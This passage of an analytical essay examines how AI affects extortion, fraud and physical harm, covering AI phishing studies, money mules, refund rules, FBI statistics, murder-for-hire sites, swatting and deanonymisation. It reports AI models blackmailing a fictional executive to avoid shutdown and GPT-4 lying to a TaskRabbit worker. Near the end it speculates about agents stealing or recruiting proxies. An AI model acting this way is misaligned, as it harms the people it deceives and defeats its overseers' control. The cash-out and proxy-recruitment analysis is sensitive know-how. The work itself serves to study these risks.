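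The best-known evidence that an AI system might deliberately threaten someone comes from Anthropic's 2025 blackmail simulations, in which models managing a fictional company's email often threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had put evidence of the affair in the inbox, so the simulations tested the models' willingness to blackmail, not their ability to get compromising information. Training can change that willingness. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

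Carlini and colleagues' work on the Enron emails suggests that a model could find such a secret by itself if somebody gave it a real inbox. An agent with an image generator and a few public photographs wouldn't need the inbox. In all the extortion cases above, though, a person made the threat.

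## Financial harm and the difficulty of getting the money out

An extortionist who frightens someone into paying still has to collect the money, and so does every other thief. Stealing from a person takes four steps:

1. Reach the victim.
2. Deceive the victim, or steal a password or other credentials.
3. Move the money out of the victim's control.
4. Keep it, by turning it into funds that nobody can trace or take back.

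AI helps mainly with the first two steps, which consist of research, writing and conversation. The last two are the cash-out, which depends on banks, identity checks and people willing to receive stolen funds. Around 2010, the difficulty of cashing out largely protected people whose passwords had been stolen, however good the scam messages were. It offers much less protection against the frauds that take the most money today, because in those the victim makes the transfer.

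### How well AI-written emails work

In the largest test of personalised AI phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 staff at a German university as part of their security training. For 3,310 people who had some information about them online, software searched the web for each person's email address, read up to five pages, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender and composed the email. A researcher with experience of phishing manually wrote emails to another 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

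| Email | Recipients | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by the researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The researcher needed about 29 minutes of work per click.

The table slightly overstates the effect of personalisation, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online. In small comparison groups of people who did, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on the generic emails, so personalisation seems to have roughly doubled the click rate among similar people rather than nearly tripled it. On the other hand, the software used fairly small models that run on private hardware, and the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Stronger models and unsuspecting victims would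 probably produce more clicks. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, but the filter flagged only one of 3,949 when Czybik and colleagues tested it.

An attacker with a single target would gain more from a better email than from a cheaper one.

The German software's 10% click rate is far below the 54% for Heiding's tool, but Heiding's tool started with each volunteer's university and field, while the German software had only an email address. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of Heiding's study, adds that the tool's profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. Neither click rate is a general success rate for AI phishing.

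More information about the target helps an attacker only if the email uses it well. In the German study, people with the most information online clicked about half as often as the rest. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from the facts in them, so the emails to these people were often less personal.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested the effect of adding detail more directly. They asked 180 American workers for their job title, their duties, a coworker's name and a project they shared. GPT-4o wrote phishing emails using different amounts of this information. The workers knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9%, when the email mentioned only the workplace, to 43.0%, when the model had all of the information. Wrong details had the opposite effect.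 One participant distrusted an email about lesson plans because the job didn't involve any.

A colleague knows who works with whom on what, which a stranger may not be able to find out. Access therefore still helps an attacker deceive the target, even when AI writes the email. People may also be less likely to report detailed emails. Among responses that rejected the link, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the detail increased, and more chose to delete it instead.

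Public posts can also supply some personal details. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-generated emails based on social media data realistic and not very suspicious.

AI can also help the defender. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97.25% of 381 emails and flagged no genuine email as phishing. But all these studies measure only whether people click or say they would, and a thief has not yet obtained any money at that point.

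### AI in romance scams

In romance-baiting scams, the scammer spends weeks preparing the victim to send money. The best evidence that AI can do this preparation is still the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, in which more participants installed an app for the AI than for the human. Participants believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. They texted each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. The AI's software broke long replies into short messages, added typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages and trusted it more than the human partner.

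Among the 22 participants, the difference was about ten people against four, and another ten people had dropped out. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle game, and this difference may explain part of the gap. Asking someone to install a free app is also a much smaller request than asking them to invest their savings.

Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested. This isn't surprising, since most messages in such a scam are friendly and harmless when read alone.

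Scam compounds already use AI for part of this work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Gressel and colleagues expect senior staff to keep handling the final stage of extracting the money themselves, because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. This is a judgement about what criminals will want to risk, and it doesn't show that an AI would fail at this stage.

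### Why a stolen password is not enough

A password gets a thief into a bank account, but taking the money out is harder. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, a paper from about 2011 on American bank customers, Florêncio and Herley argue that passwords were never the bottleneck.

The argument starts from Regulation E, a federal rule that limits what customers lose when someone makes an electronic transfer without their permission. The limit is $50 if the customer reports the loss promptly, and most banks refund everything. Banks could not afford these refunds if a password were enough to send money somewhere untraceable with no way of getting it back, because any dishonest customer could send her savings to a hidden account of her own, blame a thief and collect a refund. So it must be possible to reverse a transfer that needs only a password. Transactions that can't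 be reversed need more than a password, such as a card and PIN at a cash machine with a camera, or identification and a signature at a counter.

Stealing in small amounts doesn't solve the thief's problem. Taking $10,000 in steps of $10 requires 1,000 transfers. If the victim has a chance p of noticing each one, the chance of noticing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For the thief to have even odds of getting the full amount, p must be below 0.07%.

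Thieves therefore use money mules, people whose accounts relay stolen money. A mule often believes the work is a real job, such as handling payments from home for a foreign company. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to the mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief the other $8,100 in a Western Union transfer that nobody can reverse. When the victim reports the fraud, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

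| | Before anyone discovers the fraud | After the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule, who is probably poor. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank is left with the debt. The original victim loses time and perhaps sleep, but no money.

Mules also seem to have been scarce. Florêncio and Herley cite Cisco's 2010 annual security report, which put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity at up to 10,000 to 1. That is a security company's upper estimate, but sellers also offered logins for accounts holding a total of $10 million for $500, which suggests that the accounts were hard to empty.

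Phishers' choice of targets is further evidence that getting the money out is difficult. *Phishing and Money Mules*, a 2010 paper by Florêncio and Herley, reports that 40% of phishing sites in 2007 imitated PayPal, while less than 1% imitated any of the four largest American investment firms. The investment firms held far more money, but PayPal existed to let strangers pay each other.

If thieves already had thousands of unused passwords for every mule, a tool that helped them steal twice as many passwords would have added almost nothing to their income. The access argument works very well for this crime. But the shortage of mules limits the whole industry more than it limits one attacker, who needs only one mule to rob a particular person.

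AI may also help thieves recruit mules, because recruitment is a deception carried out by message. A language model can write the job advertisement, conduct the interview and reassure a nervous recruit. It can't do much about the problems that follow. Banks freeze accounts that receive fraudulent transfers, and at the time of the 2011 paper most mules made only one transfer. If the thief sends too much, the mule may keep the money or the bank may become suspicious.

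A recent American case shows that mules are still both useful to thieves and a weak point. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), an elderly buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in March 2025 after an email that seemed to come from a title company. The account's owner had also been deceived and told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The banks froze the account. A month later, fraudsters tricked a city government in Oregon into wiring over $6 million to the same account, and the earlier freeze helped its bank recall the money.

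### When the victim makes the transfer

The Missouri buyer made an authorised payment, a transfer that a victim is deceived into making personally. Such payments bypass much of the protection that Florêncio and Herley described, because the bank's identity checks correctly find that the real customer is making the transfer. If the bank asks for a signature or a confirming phone call, the customer provides it. The thief still needs an account to receive a bank transfer, but does not have to get past the bank's defences against impostors.

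Cryptocurrency also removes the need for a receiving bank. Anyone can create a wallet without showing identification, and no bank can reverse a payment once the network has confirmed it. The thief eventually has to turn the coins into ordinary money, which is why Gressel and colleagues found launderers among the staff of scam operations. But they cite estimates that scammers laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, so converting the coins is evidently not very hard for organised criminals, though it may be much harder for an amateur.

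Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 suggest that fraud has moved well away from stealing passwords. Account takeovers, in which a thief gets into a victim's account, cost about $360 million. Investment fraud, in which victims usually send the money themselves, cost $8.6 billion, or 24 times as much. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses.

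Some thieves prefer to send a courier to collect cash or gold from the victim. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these scams, with losses of $312 million. That is roughly $430,000 per complaint, which is enough to pay a courier.

An authorised payment still requires the victim to keep believing the story, and a scam that lasts for weeks gives other people time to interrupt it. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom had not realised they were being defrauded. The bureau estimates that contacting them saved them $226 million. One woman had been about to sell her house to invest another $500,000.

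### Refunds in the United States and Britain

Whether a victim gets the money back depends heavily on who made the transfer, especially in the United States. Regulation E protects customers against transfers that somebody else makes without permission. Florêncio and Herley point out that this protection is the same even for a customer who writes the PIN on the card. But even a careful customer who is tricked into sending the money generally has no right to a refund under the rule. Some American banks and payment services voluntarily refund victims of certain impersonation scams.

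Britain protects deceived customers much better. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund most consumers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable.

| | United States | Britain |
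|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password | Refund, with the customer's loss limited to $50 if reported promptly | Refund, in most cases |
| The victim makes a domestic transfer after a deception | No general right to a refund | Refund up to £85,000, with exceptions |
| The victim sends cryptocurrency to the thief | No general right to a refund | Outside the 2024 rules |

The British rule moves most of the loss from the victim to the banks, though it doesn't recover the money from the thief. Because the receiving bank bears part of the loss, it also has a reason to look for mules among its own customers, which could make mules scarcer.

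The rule has the weakness that Florêncio and Herley identified in easy refunds. A dishonest customer could send money to a friend, pretend to have been deceived and claim it back, so banks have to investigate claims as well as pay them. The rule also leaves fraudsters a large gap, because it doesn't cover payments abroad or victims who move savings to a cryptocurrency account in their own name before sending coins to the thief.

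### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. But investment fraud, which is costly with or without AI, makes up a much larger share of AI-related complaints than of all complaints, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as lucrative. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in losses reported in AI-related complaints. Distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, get a great deal of attention, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to them.

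The AI count could be too high because it includes any complaint that refers to AI. That would presumably include complaints from someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading bot", even if a person wrote every message, and from someone who wrongly guessed that a caller's voice was a clone.

The FBI's figure for AI-related losses could also be far too low, because victims can report only what they notice, and the FBI says many don't realise how far AI may be involved. It attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed are typical of these groups, most of that money went to operations that use ChatGPT every day. That would be more than eleven times the investment losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related. But even a perfect count would not measure how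 much AI added to the losses, because a scammer who used it to correct grammar might have taken the money without it.

The bureau's figures on recovering money also need careful reading. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, an FBI team can ask the banks involved to freeze it. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 incidents in which thieves tried to take $1.16 billion, and it froze $679 million, or 58%. In one incident, homebuyers had sent $449,000 to someone impersonating their attorneys, and the whole sum was still in the receiving account.

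This is a good result for a small minority of victims. The team acted on fewer than one complaint in 250, and the money it froze equals about 3% of all reported losses. These were probably among the easier cases, since freezing works best when the victim reports early and the money is still in a bank. For victims over 60, the share frozen was 50%.

The difficulty of cashing out therefore protects an ordinary victim less than it did in 2011. It still works when somebody reports a bank transfer within hours, but much less well when the victim has spent a month sending cryptocurrency to a supposed lover.

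### Making the target poorer without taking the money

Everything so far assumes that the attacker wants the money. Someone with a grudge may only want the target to lose it, and doesn't need a mule, a launderer or a wallet. At the end of their paper, Florêncio and Herley wrote that they thought it was good news that hackers had turned from vandalism to profit, because getting out of a bank with money is much harder than "simply smashing things up".

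It is still quite difficult to destroy someone's bank balance. If an attacker uses a stolen password to send the target's savings to a random stranger, the bank can reverse the transfer just as it would if the attacker had kept the money. Regulation E applies regardless of the attacker's motive. The target might spend weeks resolving the problem and miss a rent payment in the meantime, but should get the money back.

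Cryptocurrency offers no such protection. An attacker with access to the target's wallet can send the coins to an address that nobody controls, where no one can spend them. The attacker doesn't need a launderer, and the police have no later transaction to follow.

Persuasion may be the easiest method for a stranger. An attacker could spend weeks posing as a friend, then talk the target into a bad but legitimate investment, an expensive loan or an unnecessary lawsuit. The attacker receives nothing, so there is no suspicious account to freeze. Refund rules would probably not help either, because the company that received the money did what the customer asked. An attacker can also cause a loss indirectly, such as by spreading a smear that gets the target fired.

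AI makes more difference to talking someone into a bad financial decision than it does to theft, because most of the work is conversation. Gressel and colleagues' trial is in some ways a better model of this attack than of a scam, because the AI only had to get participants to follow a suggestion. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI could talk people into a large financial mistake, and getting them to install an app is weak evidence that it could.

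It is hard to say how often people do this. The FBI recorded $27.7 million in losses reported in harassment and stalking complaints in 2025, but it doesn't say how much of that money the harassers received. Fraud statistics would also miss a victim who made a bad investment on a false friend's advice and never learned that the friend had meant the investment to fail.

AI agents face different obstacles. An agent stealing for itself could not easily open an American bank account, which at the time of Florêncio and Herley's paper required government identification and usually a visit to a branch, but it could create a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds. An agent that already manages someone's payments could cause a loss without reaching or deceiving anybody, even by mistake. The customer might then struggle to get a refund, because the bank could argue that the customer had authorised the agent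 to pay.

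## Physical harm and the need for someone or something nearby

An attacker can carry out most thefts and threats without going near the victim, but a beating or a shooting requires somebody or something to be there. If the access argument holds for any of the four harms, it should hold for physical harm.

### Offender, target and guardian

Routine activity theory, a standard account in criminology, holds that a crime such as robbery or assault needs a motivated offender and a suitable target in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian there to prevent it. The guardian is more often a neighbour or a passer-by than a police officer. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out the theory in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), and its name reflects their argument that everyday routines determine how often the three conditions coincide. They used it to explain why American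 burglaries rose in the 1960s even though living standards were improving. More people were out at work or college, so more homes stood empty during the day.

In 2005 the criminologist Majid Yar asked how much of routine activity theory applies online, in an essay reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017). Offline, distances are fixed and people keep fairly regular hours. Online, any account is about as close as any other, and an offender can leave a message today for a target who reads it next week. Yar concluded that the theory's main concepts can be adapted to online crime, but that the theory can't be applied unchanged. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) wrote in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* that earlier empirical studies had given no clear answer, and then tested the theory on a sample of 9,161 people.

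The internet only partly relaxes the theory's premise for bodily harm. An attacker can choose and study a target online, but a person or device able to cause the injury must still be near the target when it happens. The attacker can be anywhere, like the man who advertised his former girlfriend online in 2009 and stayed away himself.

An attacker can sometimes cause physical harm from a distance through a device the target already owns. In December 2016 the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, had a seizure after somebody sent him a flashing image on Twitter. Federal agents later arrested a man in Maryland. Few people are vulnerable to this kind of attack, so a distant attacker usually has to get a device to the target or use payment, force or deception to get somebody to carry out the harm.

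### Hiring a killer from a website

People who pay for violence offline usually start with someone they know. *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) reviews earlier research in which some asked a friend for an introduction, while others approached a person they already knew to be available or an acquaintance with a violent record. Most contract killers in the United States seem to be amateurs, commonly working for someone who wants a spouse or partner dead.

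Contract killings are also surprisingly cheap. Roddy and Holt cite studies that found an average price of between $12,000 and $18,000 in Britain and about $11,200 in Australia. One proposed explanation is that the buyer and the killer trust each other, so the payment may be closer to a gift to a friend than to a wage. A buyer without such a friend needs another basis for trust.

Some websites offer to supply an attacker. Roddy and Holt collected 24 advertisements for contract violence in 2018 and 2019, 20 of them on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through software that hides their location. Among the sites that listed prices, a beating cost $2,333 on average and a basic killing $23,302, about twice the Australian offline price. Eighteen of the 24 required at least some payment in advance. Only three described when a customer might get a refund, and five offered proof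 that the job was done.

Roddy and Holt argue that these vendors' efforts to look legitimate are evidence against press reports that all such advertisements are false. This evidence is weak, because fraudsters have the same reason to look legitimate. Roddy and Holt also accept that unusually high prices may indicate that a vendor intends to cheat.

People who have seen inside murder-for-hire sites found that they were fraudulent. In 2016 Kristy Felkins of Nevada sent 12 bitcoin, then worth about $5,000, to a site called Besa Mafia to have her former husband killed. The site was a scam, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Nevada Woman Sentenced to 5 Years Prison for Hiring Hitman* (2023). She lost the money, and her former husband came to no harm from it.

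Chris Monteiro, a British security professional, discovered that he could read other customers' messages on the murder-for-hire site Besa Mafia by changing a number in the web address. He then spent years passing names to police and journalists, he told Jack Rhysider, host of the podcast Darknet Diaries. More than 900 people have appeared on the list of targets. One customer paid over $50,000 to have his wife kidnapped. Rhysider concluded from his own research that every murder-for-hire website has been fake, run by either scammers or police.

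Hundreds of people wanted somebody hurt, and many of them had money, but they still couldn't hire a stranger who would do it. This is some of the best evidence for the access argument. AI would not obviously have helped these customers, because their messages were already clear enough and they lacked someone who would actually carry out the attack. It could help the scammers, who need to keep customers believing and paying.

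Fraud is also to be expected in this market. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes widespread mistrust on dark web markets in general, where administrators often shut a site without warning and disappear with their users' funds. Customers who pay for a murder that doesn't happen can hardly complain to anyone, whereas drug buyers at least receive something they can review.

Two details of the Besa Mafia case make the shortage of hired killers less reassuring. When Monteiro called the site a fraud, its operator had somebody film a burning car beside a piece of paper with the address of Monteiro's blog on it. If the film was what it seemed, a scammer who had no killers to offer could still arrange an arson by message. And Stephen Allwine, who had paid the site $12,000 to have his wife Amy killed, later drugged and shot her himself. A shortage of hired killers gives little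 protection against an attacker who lives with the target. VICE, whose reporter saw the list of targets, found that other people on it had also become homicide victims.

### Gangs that recruit teenagers

Hired violence exists, and Rhysider exaggerates when he calls hitmen in general pretty much a myth. European police call the current form violence as a service. In April 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a taskforce called GRIMM to tackle it. The taskforce made 280 arrests in its first year and identified more than 1,400 people linked to the trade, according to *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (Blackburn, 2026).

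Europol divides the work into four roles, described in Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*. The arrest figures are from Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) and cover the taskforce's first months.

| Role | Part in the crime | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator | Orders and pays for it, usually from a different country | 6 |
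| Recruiter | Finds someone to do it, mostly through messaging apps and games | 84 |
| Enabler | Arranges tools, transport, contacts and money | 40 |
| Perpetrator | Commits the act | 63 |

Only 3% of those arrested had ordered the violence. There are probably fewer instigators to catch, since one may order many attacks, but the division of labour also protects them. The perpetrator is the only one who has to be near the victim, and is often a teenager with no criminal record.

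Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues (2026) report in *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* that minors had carried out at least ten contract killings in Western Europe since the taskforce began, along with more than 100 other crimes such as bombings, stabbings and kidnappings. Offers in Sweden ranged from €3,000 to €40,000. The gangs often don't pay, particularly if the police catch the recruit, and most recruits get caught.

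One of the killings they describe went badly even for the people who ordered it. In March 2025 a 16-year-old in Stockholm shot dead Rio Berg, also 16, as Rio left a gym with friends, mistaking him for someone else. Police found the shooter less than an hour later, a few hundred feet away, with the gun still in his jacket, waiting for a taxi somebody had ordered for him. Europol's 2025 threat assessment, quoted by Security Management, warns that perpetrators increasingly know little about their victims or the area, which endangers bystanders. A clumsy recruit also makes the intended target a bit safer.

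The shooter told investigators that he had a debt to pay off and that another teenager he knew had offered to bring him into the encrypted chat groups where people hand out such jobs. So although the system runs on anonymous messages, he got in through an acquaintance. Other recruits have no local ties. GI-TOC, a research network that studies organised crime, describes a shooting in Hamburg by a recruit the organisers brought in for that one job, who appears to have had no connection with the city's underworld.

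Most of the customers are drug gangs, which have money, weapons and a reputation that frightens recruits into keeping their promises. Someone who hates a former business partner has none of these. But S-RM (2026), a security consultancy, lists people with personal or commercial grievances against companies among those who order attacks. It also found someone on a Russian-language forum offering to inflict serious injury for $5,000. It is unknown whether that person would have carried out an attack, and Besa Mafia is a reason to doubt it.

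In physical harm, AI is best suited to recruiting people. *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI*, from the EU–Latin America cooperation programme EL PACCTO 2.0, finds that AI lowers the cost, skill and language barriers to recruitment without changing how it works. The study calls recruitment with no human involved "nascent but already credible", which is a judgement about the trend rather than a count of cases. Fortune (2026) reports Europol's finding that terrorist groups have used AI-powered bots to boost recruitment and AI apps to research attacks. None of this evidence measures how many people a bot persuaded who would otherwise have refused.

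The enabler's job is harder to automate. An AI agent can book a taxi, but somebody still has to supply a weapon, and the recruit has to get away afterwards.

### Forcing or deceiving someone

An attacker with leverage over a third person can use them as a proxy without paying. Europol's 2026 assessment notes that people who extort children for sexual images increasingly demand other things as well, including violent acts. Coercion avoids the trust problem that defeats buyers on the dark web, because a secret gives the attacker some hold over the proxy after the conversation ends. AI may supply some of that leverage, since fabricated images can now be used in place of a real secret, though there seem to be no figures on how often fakes have led to violence.

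Deception can work without any leverage. In February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died. Both women said they had believed they were taking part in a prank for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both, and one pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

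The lie was simple, and a language model could generate one like it. But North Korean agents had also met the women, paid them for earlier pranks, obtained the poison and known when Kim would be at the airport, which together were far beyond an ordinary attacker's abilities.

### Swatting

The police are the easiest armed people to summon. Swatting sends them to someone's home through a false emergency report, so the police, who count as guardians in routine activity theory, become the source of danger.

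In December 2017 two American men quarrelled over a game of Call of Duty with a $1.50 wager on it. One of them asked Tyler Barriss, who had a history of hoax calls, to swat the other. The intended target had given an old address in Wichita, Kansas. Barriss phoned the Wichita authorities from Los Angeles and pretended to be a man who had shot his father and was holding the rest of the family hostage. Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old who lived at the address and had no part in the quarrel, came to the door, and an officer shot him dead. A federal judge sentenced Barriss to 20 years.

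Barriss was more than a thousand miles away and had no accomplice in Wichita, no weapon and no AI. He needed only a phone line and an address, and even the address was wrong. The case is a serious counterexample to any claim that a stranger can't physically harm a target from far away.

Swatting rarely kills anyone. Kevin Kolbye, a former FBI agent who worked on swatting, estimated that the United States had more than 1,000 incidents in 2019. Very few deaths are publicly known. One was that of Mark Herring of Tennessee, who had a fatal heart attack in 2020 when police surrounded his home after a hoax call by people who wanted his Twitter name. On those figures, the chance that a given call kills someone is well under 1%. Swatting is therefore a much more reliable way to terrify a family than to kill someone.

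In 2023, Joseph Cox reported for Motherboard that an account called Torswats was selling swatting calls made in a computer-generated voice. The caller was Alan Filion, a teenager in California, who admitted making more than 375 hoax and threat calls. He received a four-year sentence in 2025.

The synthetic voice hid the caller's age and accent, and software doesn't get tired or nervous. But Barriss was convincing enough with his own voice, so it isn't clear that a synthetic one makes police more likely to come. AI probably increases the number of calls and the caller's confidence more than the chance that any one call succeeds. A voice agent that could answer a dispatcher's questions would help more, since it could allow someone who would otherwise panic on the phone to make the call.

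Avoiding arrest is still difficult. Police caught both Barriss and Filion, and a disguised voice doesn't hide payment records or boasts to friends. The target's safety depends mostly on what the officers do when they arrive, which no caller controls. Seattle's police let residents who fear swatting register their address in advance, so that dispatchers can warn the officers on the way. Measures like this make a false call less dangerous even when nobody recognizes it as false.

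### Drones and connected equipment

A device can replace the person near the target, as states have shown. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Israel had killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh the year before with a gun operated from outside Iran. AI software corrected for the signal delay and the movement of his car, but agents inside Iran had to bring in the gun, assemble it and put it beside the right road. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon, after Israel had spent years getting control of the supply. In both operations, getting the device to the target was the largest part of the work.

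War has made it cheaper to physically harm one person. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides attack individuals with small drones that cost a few hundred dollars, and a United Nations commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian forces had used them to hunt civilians in and around Kherson. The operators have an army that supplies explosives and training, and they don't have to fear the police.

Individuals have done much less. Jason Muzzicato, a Pennsylvania man, had a drone and home-made bombs. In 2019, people near his former girlfriend's home reported explosions, and prosecutors said he had used the drone to drop explosives on her property. No one was hurt, and he went to prison for five years on weapons and aviation charges. He knew where she lived. Using a drone would have made escape easier because he didn't have to walk up to the house, but he still had to be close enough to fly it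 there.

Attacks on connected equipment could in theory come from anywhere. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software fix for security flaws in about 465,000 pacemakers. It knew of no patients harmed by attackers using those flaws.

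Here the target has already put the device in place, so the obstacle is skill, which AI supplies. The argument that the need for access protects people is therefore weaker for a hackable car than for a drone. The attacker must still find a flaw in the particular model the target owns before the manufacturer fixes it. That is a lot of work for one victim, but this kind of work is getting easier. The absence of known injuries so far reflects the limited skill and patience of past attackers more than the safety of the equipment.

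Most people who have misused connected locks, cameras and thermostats in homes have been partners who already had the password. This misuse frightens and confines people more often than it injures them.

### AI agents that hire people

An AI agent has no body, but it can pay a person to act for it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an early example. During safety tests, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher carried out parts of the process, so the test was evidence that the model could lie to a contractor, but not that it could find and manage one by itself.

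In February 2026 a site called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and agents can search the listings and offer them jobs such as collecting a parcel or attending an event. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, but there was much less real work. Reece Rogers of Wired offered himself for hire, found mainly publicity stunts for AI start-ups, and earned nothing. The early record suggests that many people are willing to take instructions from software, but that few agents had useful work for them.

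No known case connects such a platform with an injury. Openly requesting violence on one would be foolish, because it would create a payment record and show a written order to people with good reason to report it.

The more plausible danger is a request that looks harmless. Amy Boyer's killer got her work address through a hired caller. A worker who delivers an envelope or checks whether somebody still lives at an address may not know what the errand is for, and an agent can handle many such errands at once. This makes it easier to locate and watch a person. To injure the target through a proxy, however, the attacker still has to find someone willing to commit an obvious attack or build a deception as elaborate as the one in Kuala Lumpur.

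### Finding out where the target is

The attacker must also give any proxy or device the target's location. Many Americans' home addresses were easy to find before AI, because data brokers and people-search sites sell them. Vance Boelter is charged with killing the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home in June 2025. According to an FBI affidavit, his notebooks listed 11 of these services. If an attacker knows the target's name and the address is for sale, better AI makes the target only a little easier to find.

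AI adds much more when the target is known only by a pseudonym. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of Reddit users and asked them to guess personal attributes such as home town, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators. In one example, the user mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. A city is much less specific than a home address, though, and these models are now several generations old.

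In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues went beyond inferring people's attributes and identified them by name. In one test, they tried to match accounts on the discussion site Hacker News with the same people's LinkedIn profiles. Their method found up to 68% of the true matches, with nine in ten of its proposed matches correct, while the best older technique found almost none. They could check the results only because these users had linked the two accounts themselves, and the researchers removed those links before the test. People who work at hiding their identity should be harder to find. Still, a made-up name now gives much less protection to someone who argues with strangers online.

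Photographs can also reveal where they were taken. PIGEON, a system that Stanford researchers built in 2023, located street-level pictures to within 25 kilometres over 40% of the time and beat one of the world's best players of the geography game GeoGuessr. That accuracy narrows the search for a person but is not enough to find their exact location.

An attacker who has an address may also be wrong about who is there. Finch died because an address was out of date, and Rio Berg died because a recruit misidentified him. An attacker who relies on inference and a stranger may well hurt somebody, but is less likely to hurt the intended person than the accuracy figures suggest. Someone who shares a house or an office with the target doesn't have this problem.

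### Asking strangers until one agrees

For an attacker with no friends to ask and no gang, the hardest step is usually finding a proxy. A simple model shows which kinds of help would matter. Suppose the attacker approaches one stranger after another. Each has a chance a of agreeing and going through with it, and a chance r of making a report that gets the attacker caught. The rest do neither, and the attacker moves on. If there are always more strangers to ask, the chance of finding a proxy before getting caught is:

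P = a / (a + r)

If a is 1% and r is 5%, P is one in six. P doesn't depend on how many people the attacker can contact in a day, so an AI that only sends more messages leads to a proxy or an arrest sooner, without changing the odds of either. In phishing, by contrast, most failed attempts have almost no consequences for the attacker.

AI raises P if it picks more receptive people or persuades them, which raises a, or if it conceals who is asking, which lowers r. If only one in ten of those reports still led to the attacker, r would fall to 0.5% and P would rise to two in three. European gangs have tried to change both a and r without much need for AI. They look for teenagers who have debts or want to belong, and they put recruiters between themselves and the police.

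A lone attacker has worse odds, because the websites that advertise killers are frauds or police operations and most ordinary people refuse. For an AI agent acting by itself, r would be the chance that somebody shuts down its accounts. A shutdown is less of a deterrent than prison, but the agent would have to earn or steal the money it offers and persuade the recruit that the money is real.

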